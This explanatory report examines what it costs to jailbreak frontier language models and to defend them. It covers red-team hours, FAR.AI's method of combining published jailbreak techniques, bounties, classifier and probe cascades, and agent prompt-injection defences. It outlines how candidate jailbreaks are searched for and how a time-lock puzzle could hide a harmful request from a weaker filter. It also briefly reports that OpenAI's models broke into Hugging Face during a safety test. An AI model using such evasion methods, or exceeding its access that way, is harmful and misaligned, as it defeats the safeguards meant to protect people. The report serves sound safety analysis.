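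Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The break gave attackers almost nothing new but took a leading product offline for nearly three weeks, so the attacker's hours leave out most of its impact.

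Anthropic later published a draft scale that grades cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 instead of classifying them only as universal or not. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The scale gives more information than a yes or no, but finding no jailbreaks at the top grade, "critical", may not rule out a universal one. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores zero for ease of obtaining it, so it might not be graded critical even if it worked on everything.

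In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which is a weaker claim than that nobody had found a universal one. The card also reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. The firm submitted 11 possible breaks on individual tasks. Anthropic judged that ten consisted of requests its rules allow individually, and that the other, finding and fixing a flaw, was allowed outright. Four of the sessions ended in a working exploit, but only with help from a second, less capable model.

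The rules had also changed. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was the main thing the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic also changed the task list for its automated attacker, and the September card has no section on AISI's testing of the safeguards. Each change may be reasonable, but together they make it impossible to tell from the cards whether the expert hours needed rose or fell. Anthropic did run the revised automated test on both models and found them about equally robust.

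### Success rates at the end of 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* applies the same tests to models from different companies, so it is better for comparing developers than their own system cards. It reports how often jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeed. The last two columns below convert the November 2026 rates into the average number of attempts per successful jailbreak, assuming that every attempt is equally likely to succeed.

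| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts per break, chemical | Attempts per break, biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 71 | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 43 | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 18 | 16 |

For requests about chemical weapons, an attacker would need about four times as many attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra as against Gemini 4 Neon, and for requests about biological weapons, about twice as many. These ratios are rough because requests differ greatly in difficulty.

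These numbers are far smaller than the 198,000 attempts per high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's 2026 test. The tests used different models, and Gray Swan counts one successful attempt as a break, while Anthropic's contestants had to find a single strategy that worked on at least six of eight questions. Gray Swan also reuses attacks from its public contests in its tests, so its attempt counts exclude the work of the people who first wrote them.

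In Gray Swan's public contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, which covered 24 models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That is an almost fortyfold difference, about as large as the gap between AISI's two systems. Gray Swan also reports that 4,508 red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 of the red-teamers, about a quarter, achieved any break.

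## Estimates in dollars of what a jailbreak costs

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would pay in model fees to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The headline figures range from $58 to more than $14,000. They come from two different calculations, and neither includes the attacker's labour.

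### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The team usually rewrote the published versions, because companies tend to patch exact copies. The software drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand, favouring techniques that tend to work.

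The targets were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). There were 360 test requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical content without giving a motive, and half were openly malicious.

Running every candidate on every request against all four models would have taken over two million conversations, so the team used three stages and dropped the failures after each one. It judged every combination of candidate, model and domain separately.

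| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that had to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The software that graded the answers was checked against 600 answers that people had also labelled. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses are spread evenly across requests, a jailbreak has to work about 98% of the time to reach the 75% threshold. FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks by its own definition and overstated the cost of finding one.

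### The price formula

The simpler of FAR.AI's two calculations divides the total spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The other estimates what an attacker would spend to find one and then stop:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success × redundancy factor

The imagined attacker takes candidates in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If a candidate works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on more requests, for a total of 103.

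The figure of 103 comes from the statistics of telling a good jailbreak from a borderline one. FAR.AI allows a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak that really works only 75% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. The number of tests needed is

K = [ (1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10 ]² = 102.6

which rounds up to 103. The two square roots measure how much results vary by luck at each success rate. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the 5% and 80% chances, and 0.10 is the gap between the two success rates. Halving that gap to five percentage points would raise the number of tests to 441. Someone who wants an answer to one particular request has no reason to run even 103.

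In an example with invented figures, each attempt costs 2 cents, 5% of candidates pass the screen, one candidate in 200 is universal, and the formula's redundancy factor is 1.5.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per candidate | 8 + 5% × 95 | 12.75 |
| Cost per candidate | 12.75 × $0.02 | $0.255 |
| Cost of 200 candidates | $0.255 × 200 | $51 |
| After the redundancy factor | $51 × 1.5 | about $77 |

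An attacker who skipped the screen and ran 103 tests on every candidate would pay $618. FAR.AI's own estimates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are roughly five to eleven times higher without screening than with it, depending on the model and domain.

The redundancy factor measures how much the working jailbreaks resemble each other. If two jailbreaks work equally well and have half of their combined techniques in common, the factor is 1.5. If they have nothing in common, it is 1. FAR.AI reasons that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. That is reasonable as a measure of the model's exposure, but it fits poorly in an estimate of search cost. An attacker drawing candidates at random from a fixed list finds a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are alike, so in the example that attacker would actually pay $51.

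### What it cost to break each model

In the table, a universal jailbreak is one that passed in at least one domain. The first two cost figures, $58 and $278, are simple averages, and the figures in the rows by domain come from the search formula.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, of 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal, of 500 expert-built candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
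| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Search formula: chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Search formula: radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Search formula: explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Search formula: cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
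| Search formula: biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The whole random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, based on the average cost per jailbreak multiplied by the number of jailbreaks found.

The formula gives higher figures than the averages because each success counts for less. It applies the redundancy factor and also discounts candidates that only just passed. A jailbreak with a measured success rate of exactly 75% counts as little more than a third of a success, while one at 80% counts almost in full.

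FAR.AI also calculated averages for single domains, which can be lower than the average for the whole model. Suppose searching each of the five domains costs $10, and the whole search finds one jailbreak that works in all of them. The average is then $10 in each domain but $50 for the model, because the model's average includes all the spending but counts the jailbreak only once.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, gives Grok 4.5's average cost in the cyber domain as $24, its lowest in any domain. Under the search formula, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 was broken. This difference could arise if many of the cyber jailbreaks were close variants or narrow passes. The ranking of domains within a model depends on the method, but Grok 4.5 is easier to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro under both methods. The launch statement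 also describes the $58 attack as drawing harmful information across every domain tested. The technical results contradict this, since no candidate was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology.

Expertise made a large difference. Of the expert red-teamer's 500 candidates, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Breaking Grok 4.5 would take 1.3 tries on average with that list, compared with about 16 with the random list. The two lists did well and badly in nearly the same domains, so the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had also found.

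The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology, the domain companies screen most heavily, in any of the four models. FAR.AI sent each model the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the company's system blocked them before the model began to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 blocked more than 80% of the biology requests this way but none about explosives or cyberattacks. Claude Fable 5 blocked every request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few of the explosives requests before answering but still had no universal jailbreak in that domain, so other defenses can work too.

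### What the estimates leave out

The $58 covers only the model's answers. The calculation assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and leaves out the cost of the time spent building or running it. The launch statement suggests that a person could find the ingredients of some jailbreaks online in about fifteen minutes, but the team then had to adapt and combine them. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, one 40-hour week of that work would cost $4,000, or 69 times the fee. The formula also leaves out the cost of accounts lost to bans.

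FAR.AI left out adaptive methods, which use the response to each query to revise the attack, because the team considered them too expensive to run across so many candidates and requests. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. A single attacker with one target pays much less. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's earlier classifiers cost only about $330 in fees once it was built.

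The $14,200 is therefore a limit on one kind of search. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that by early August 2026 somebody had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The limit is also questionable as a figure for FAR.AI's own search. With no successes, the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI substitutes 3.0 successes, using the same 95% rule that turns N hours without a break into a rate below 3/N. But the resulting $14,200 is the same for every model, even though the companies charge different fees, and the same with and without screening. With screening, if hardly any candidate passes, an attacker makes about 8 attempts per candidate instead of 103, and the same reasoning would give a limit of around $1,100.

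The counts of successful candidates are a firmer basis for comparing the models than the dollar estimates, because their ratios depend much less on fees or on the formula's settings. None of 1,000 random candidates was universal against either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so one can be 95% confident that the rate for each is below 0.3%. The rate was 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.3% for Grok 4.5, the latter at least twenty times as high as for the first two models.

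### What changed between versions

FAR.AI also tested three older models two weeks before it tested their successors. Ten of the expert-built candidates were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, and the random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. SpaceXAI seems to have fixed biology without making the other domains any harder to break.

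FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or in the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The test can't show whether the newer pair is stronger, because the older pair already had the best possible score. Anthropic's automated attacks, however, succeeded far less often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. FAR.AI intended its method as a minimal standard, and it is good at finding weakly defended models, but ranking the strong ones would take harder attacks.

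The gap between the companies probably opened before the leaderboard started. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The leaderboard has no dollar estimates for models from before these deployments, so it can't be used to measure how much the defences raised the cost of a jailbreak.

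### Falling model prices

The estimated cost of a jailbreak is proportional to the price per attempt. If a company halves its fees, the estimated cost of jailbreaking its model also halves, even though the model's safeguards haven't changed.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

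If prices fell 13-fold a year, a $58 search would cost about $4.50 after one year and 34 cents after two. This applies only to an attacker who is content with today's level of ability and can switch to a cheaper model that provides it. That model may have better or worse safeguards. An attacker who wants the most capable model has to pay its current fees, which may not fall at all.

High prices also limit access to a new ability only briefly. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after models first reach a given score, at 66% a quarter, and that the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, the price would fall by 88% in two quarters.

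Defenders benefit from the same trend, because a safeguard classifier is also a model that has to reach a certain standard. In the invented example, the attacker pays $77 for about 3,800 attempts at 2 cents each. If the company spends a tenth of a cent to screen each query and both prices fall 13-fold, the attacker pays about $6, the company's screening bill falls by 92%, and the ratio between their costs stays the same.

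The outcome then depends on how each side uses the savings. For the same money, the company could screen every query with a classifier that does 13 times as much computing as the old one, and the attacker could make 13 times as many attempts. Howe and colleagues' experiments with small classifiers suggest that an equal increase in computing on both sides favours the attacker, but the experiments measured adversarial training, not screening.

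Wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts won't necessarily fall along with model fees, so an estimate that covers only fees will describe a shrinking share of what an attacker pays. It will also make safeguards look weaker each year even if breaking them takes as many attempts as before. Comparisons across years should use the number of attempts, which is the dollar figure divided by the price per attempt.

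### What laboratories pay for jailbreaks

Another kind of dollar figure comes from bounties, the rewards companies sometimes offer for reporting a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the leading laboratories' arrangements in August 2026 and found that most had no bounty for jailbreaks.

| Company | How it handled reports of jailbreaks, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks; accepted applicants only, under a confidentiality agreement |
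| Anthropic | Similar bounty for the same domains; separate cyber channel for Claude Fable 5, open to anyone but unpaid |
| Google DeepMind | Excluded from its programme for reporting flaws; users can flag an answer inside the product |
| SpaceXAI | Excluded from its bounty; an email address for problems with the model |
| Meta | Excluded |

Barton-Cooper once sent a universal jailbreak to the SpaceXAI address and received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI and Google, whose models FAR.AI broke most cheaply, were among the companies that paid nothing for such reports.

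Anthropic's top prize for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in its first contest to as much as $35,000 in later ones. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top award in its bug bounty to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That award is for exceptional critical findings in the company's general security programme, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's jailbreak prize. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes across 19 public contests since September 2024, or about 12 cents for each of the 8.5 million conversations.

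Bigger prizes might mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, but they might equally mean that the companies have more to lose from one or want to attract better testers. The size of a bounty can't show which, because one buyer sets it rather than a market. That buyer also writes the rules and judges whether a submission meets them, often against criteria it keeps private. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the confidentiality agreement can stop researchers from publishing a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it, which makes the deal worth less to anyone building a reputation. A criminal seller takes more legal risk but could sell the same jailbreak to several buyers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel may have an incentive to sell on a black market.

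Bounties also pay for success rather than time. The prizes in Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration averaged about $15 per hour of participants' time, but four people received all of the money. A 1% chance of winning $35,000 is worth $350 on average, which covers 3.5 hours of work at $100 an hour. A prize may go unclaimed because the people who could have won it had better-paid things to do.

A bounty is also practical only once jailbreaks are fairly rare. FAR.AI's two lists contained 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If SpaceXAI paid a hypothetical $10,000 for each, it would owe about $4.5 million for jailbreaks that an attacker with the right tools can find for $58 in fees. Many of them share techniques, so the company could refuse to pay for near-duplicates, but it would save more by running a similar search itself before opening a bounty.

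## What safeguards cost the companies that run them

Anthropic has published the computing requirements and refusal rates of two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025 and January 2026. The newer system uses about 1/29 as much computing as the older one, but the refusal rate has fallen much less.

### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues, who built the first version, began with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that separates forbidden topics from permitted ones. For chemical weapons, one forbidden category is acquiring restricted chemicals, and one permitted category is explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list is essential for keeping over-refusal low. The team turned the rules into classifiers in five steps:

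1. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model that has read descriptions of jailbreak techniques writes further attacks.
4. The team trains one small language model to judge inputs and another to judge outputs, adding harmless queries from contractors so that the classifiers learn what to let through.
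5. The team sets the score at which each classifier blocks.

When a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate fresh examples, which saves collecting and labelling them by hand.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt. After every token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but some harmful text may appear before the cutoff. In a test with about 10,000 attacks, this happened 1.17% of the time.

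Each classifier added protection. In a sample of attacks from Anthropic's first prize contest, 14% succeeded against a model with only refusal training, 2% against the model with the input classifier added, and 0.5% against the model with both classifiers.

The blocking score strongly affects ordinary users. The prototype that withstood the first contest refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues lengthened the permitted list, adjusted the blocking scores and trained the classifiers from a smaller model.

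### What the 2025 version cost

That version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Sharma and colleagues estimated from Anthropic's list prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges. The average input was 19,323 tokens and the average answer was 607. Both classifiers came from the same small model, and about 97% of the text they had to read was input, so screening was expensive mainly because conversations and attached documents are long.

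The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points compared with the same model without classifiers. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The 0.38-point increase applies only to rules about chemical weapons. When the team used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear harms, the false-positive rate was about 1.74% of production traffic. Each new forbidden subject is likely to add more refusals.

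In return, the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%.

### What the 2026 version cost

The older design could miss attacks in which the question and the answer each looked harmless when read alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced its two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to break but needed 50% more computing. The team then built two designs that needed less computing.

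| Design | Computing (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Light classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Internal detector, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving, which compares the last design with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four (150 ÷ 3.5 = 43). Compared with the older design, the saving is 29-fold. Anthropic puts the last design's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. This is consistent with the relative figures, since 3.5% of the older design's 23.7% overhead is 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, because the stronger classifier costs the same to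 run whichever model it protects.

Anthropic also describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the two rates come from different measurements. Cunningham and colleagues found that the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final design refuses more queries than the two designs immediately before it, around 500 per million compared with 360 for the one that was cheaper to run. These rates count all refusals, including any that were justified.

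### Why a cascade is cheap

The last two designs are cascades, in which only suspicious exchanges reach the expensive second stage. The cost is

cost per exchange = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

If one reading by the stronger classifier costs one unit, 100 exchanges cost:

| Arrangement | First stage, per exchange | Share escalated | Cost of 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
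| Stronger classifier reads everything | None | 100% | 100 |
| Light classifier first | 0.33 | 10% | 43 |
| Internal detector first | Almost 0 | 5.5% | 5.5 |

The internal detector removes nearly all of the first-stage cost. The drop from 43 to 5.5 is a factor of 7.9, which matches the reported eightfold saving.

Using the detector costs one-eighteenth as much as having the stronger classifier read everything. Newer models and more efficient software had already made the stronger classifier about three times cheaper to run. Together these would give a 55-fold saving, more than the 43-fold saving in the paper, so the formula must leave out some of the real system's costs.

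The first stage can also flag harmless exchanges without blocking them. It escalates 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so only one escalated exchange in 110 ends in a refusal. If the first stage blocked everything it flagged, the system would be unusable.

### Detectors that read internal signals

As a language model works out its next token, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers call the detector a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

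score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher score means the exchange looks more harmful. The probe adds only these multiplications and additions to the model's own computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

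The probe must score every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange can open with many harmless words, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give those words high harm scores. The team therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't block an answer.

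On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the finished probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the stronger classifier. The two tended to miss different attacks, so the production system combines their scores for escalated exchanges, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Its weights also fit only one model's activations, so a company has to train a new probe for each model it releases, though the training is cheap.

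### Side effects of other defences

Anthropic could spread the work of designing its classifiers over an enormous number of queries. Many published defences are much simpler but cost more per query or degrade the model's ordinary answers more. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects for 11 defences on six open-weight models. The table shows five of the defences on Qwen2-7B.

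| Defence | What it does | Unsafe questions answered | Everyday requests fully refused | Maths problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.0% | 1.6% | 80% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks statistically unusual text | 14.0% | 43.3% | 80% |
| LlamaGuard | A second model checks the answer | 14.0% | 3.2% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | Runs several altered copies of the prompt | 11.0% | 3.5% | 72% |
| Intention Analysis | The model works out the user's intention first | 9.0% | 9.8% | 30% |
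| Self-Defend | The model checks the request first | 0.5% | 36.6% | 50% |

Self-Defend blocked nearly all the unsafe questions, but it also refused over a third of everyday requests and lowered the maths score by 30 points. On another model, Mistral-7B, it refused 68% of everyday requests and reduced the maths score from 55% to about 1%. LlamaGuard did not affect the maths score, but it lowered accuracy on law questions from 31% to 10% on Qwen2-7B. A company that tested only one kind of task could easily miss losses this large.

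The perplexity filter fully refused 43% to 45% of everyday requests on each of the six models Zhang and colleagues tested, and on Qwen2-7B it reduced the share of unsafe questions answered by only one percentage point. They recommend it as the safest default for general-purpose assistants because it preserves accuracy and adds almost no computation, but these results don't support that recommendation. The filter might do better against the strings of gibberish that gradient attacks produce, since the unsafe questions in this test were ordinary sentences.

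*SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) did test attacks of that kind and counted the extra text the model has to process for each query.

| Defence | Extra tokens per query | Extra delay, checks run one after another | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| SmoothLLM | 4,260 | 2.0 seconds | 7% |
| Erase-and-check | About 9,000 | 4.2 seconds | 4% |
| SecurityLingua | 32 | 0.025 seconds | 1% |

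SmoothLLM and Erase-and-check need a lot of computation because they process 10 and 20 variations of each prompt, respectively. SecurityLingua, the team's own method, uses a small separate model to pick out the words that reveal what the user wants, then gives them to the main model along with the original prompt. This adds 32 tokens to the main model's input, not counting the small model's own processing. The attacks came from a public benchmark and were not designed to defeat SecurityLingua, so the attack success rate may be higher than 1% against attacks that are.

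The prompts in this test were only about 290 tokens long. Ten copies of an average-length input from Sharma and colleagues' sample would total over 190,000 tokens. A defence that seems expensive but affordable on a benchmark can therefore cost too much to run in a product where people paste in long documents.

### Prompt-injection defences for agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to read email or make payments. Each task takes many steps, so a defence that adds a little work to each step can add a lot overall. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared five defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer. All five defences use ordinary code to limit what the agent may do. An episode is one attempt at a task. The last column divides tokens per episode by the share of tasks completed under attack.

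| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per episode | Tokens per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 | 56,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 | 156,000 |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 | 169,000 |
| DRIFT | 1.5% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 | 81,000 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 | 344,000 |
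| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 | 59,000 |

CapLite, the researchers' own design, uses 39% fewer tokens per episode than an agent with no defence, but it finishes far fewer tasks and costs slightly more per completed task. The main drawback of every defence in the table is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Even without an attack, CaMeL and CapLite completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent.

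The first four defences rely on the agent's own model to write the program, plan or rules that the code then enforces. Small models often write these badly. CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes, depending on the model, and each failure can trigger up to ten rounds of repair, which helps explain the 93,700 tokens. Within the Gemma 4 family, the share of episodes without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest. These figures therefore probably overstate what CaMeL would cost with a leading commercial model.

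CapLite has the model list the actions it will take after seeing only the user's request. Code then applies rules the model didn't write, allowing an action only if details such as the recipient and the amount appear in that request. Hidden instructions can't add or redirect a payment, but they can still affect the wording of a message or the agent's final answer. When a detail is missing, CapLite asks the user to confirm it. The study counted those cases, 8% to 12% of the total, as failures. In a real product, some would succeed after the user took the time to confirm.

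### Staff, testing and blocked work

Papers on safeguards usually report computing but not salaries. The contributor list in Cunningham and colleagues' paper gives a rough idea of where the labour goes. Of the 29 authors, all at Anthropic, it lists 14 as building infrastructure, one as monitoring the classifiers on real traffic and two as red-teaming. Some of the engineering is also security work. During the first prize contest, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

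Labour like this is a fixed cost, so it matters less to a company with more traffic. Suppose a team of 15 engineers costs $6 million a year and reduces the screening overhead for the same model from 23.7% to 1%. A company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would save $227 million, while one that spends $10 million would save $2.3 million, less than the team costs. With these invented figures, the work pays for itself only if a company spends more than about $26 million a year on computing.

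Outside testers add to the cost. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 during the first contest, which looks small beside a team's salaries, but contests are only part of the testing before a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that the independent firms doing some of this work need more and more computing for their tests, and that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several firms may have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it.

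The material for harder tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a hacking benchmark made of serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy them at $50,000 to $100,000 each, so 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company replied that its model could find new flaws itself. Testing can also cause damage. Shortly before the Axios article appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

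Blocking legitimate work mostly harms people outside the company. Refusals don't fall evenly, so an overall refusal rate of 0.05% can mean a much higher rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of queries concerned biology and chemistry, and all the refusals fell on them, scientists would see one in twenty of those queries blocked. The same calculation applies to any small group whose legitimate work resembles what the classifier is meant to block. Security researchers are in a similar position, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit.

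A company notices these refusals only if customers complain or leave. It therefore has more financial reason to care about its average refusal rate than about a small laboratory that gave up on a project.

### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Every safeguard that is cheap to run uses a small program to supervise a much larger one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this supervision can fail completely. Informally, their main theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

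The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing, even with many machines working in parallel. The version in the proof asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes and mod n means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r over and over, t times in a row. The maker knows them and can take a shortcut. If n is 2,048 bits long and t is one billion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion. Cryptographers believe that no general shortcut exists, but nobody has proved it.

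In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using a puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough computing power to solve the puzzle and read the request. The filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Giving the filter more computing power helps only once it can do nearly as much as the model, at which point it is no longer cheap to run.

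Two further theorems drop the limit on the filter's speed and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, which in practice means any filter that can't break modern encryption. Both require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a public key and holding the matching private key. A fourth theorem, on filters that check the model's outputs, describes a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter uses more computing power than the model.

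The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that any company's model is one. The model in the main proof is an ordinary language model with a puzzle-solving routine added. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity before it was used to steal over $60 million in 2016.

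The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible model, but it doesn't show how much a weak filter adds to the cost of breaking an ordinary one, which would be the most useful quantity for estimating costs. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most machine-written jailbreaks without such a guarantee. The theorem about answers also applies only when the harm is hard to recognise, and a plain set of instructions for making a weapon is fairly easy to spot.

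All four results concern filters that have no access to the model's internals, so they don't apply to probes or show that probes are safe. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't provide safety on their own. Cost is another reason to read the model's internals, since the probe made Anthropic's screening cheap. But a company that rents a closed model from another firm has no access to its activations, so it has to screen with separate classifiers, which cost more, or rely on whatever the model's owner provides.

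## Attacks on training data and on model weights

In the studies covered so far, attackers left the model unchanged and looked for an input that would break it. Other attackers tamper with the training data before the developer uses it, or alter the model's parameters after training. Some copy a model through its public interface and can then drop its safeguards. The cost of jailbreaking the best-defended models has risen since 2024, but several of the attacks in this section still cost only tens or hundreds of dollars.

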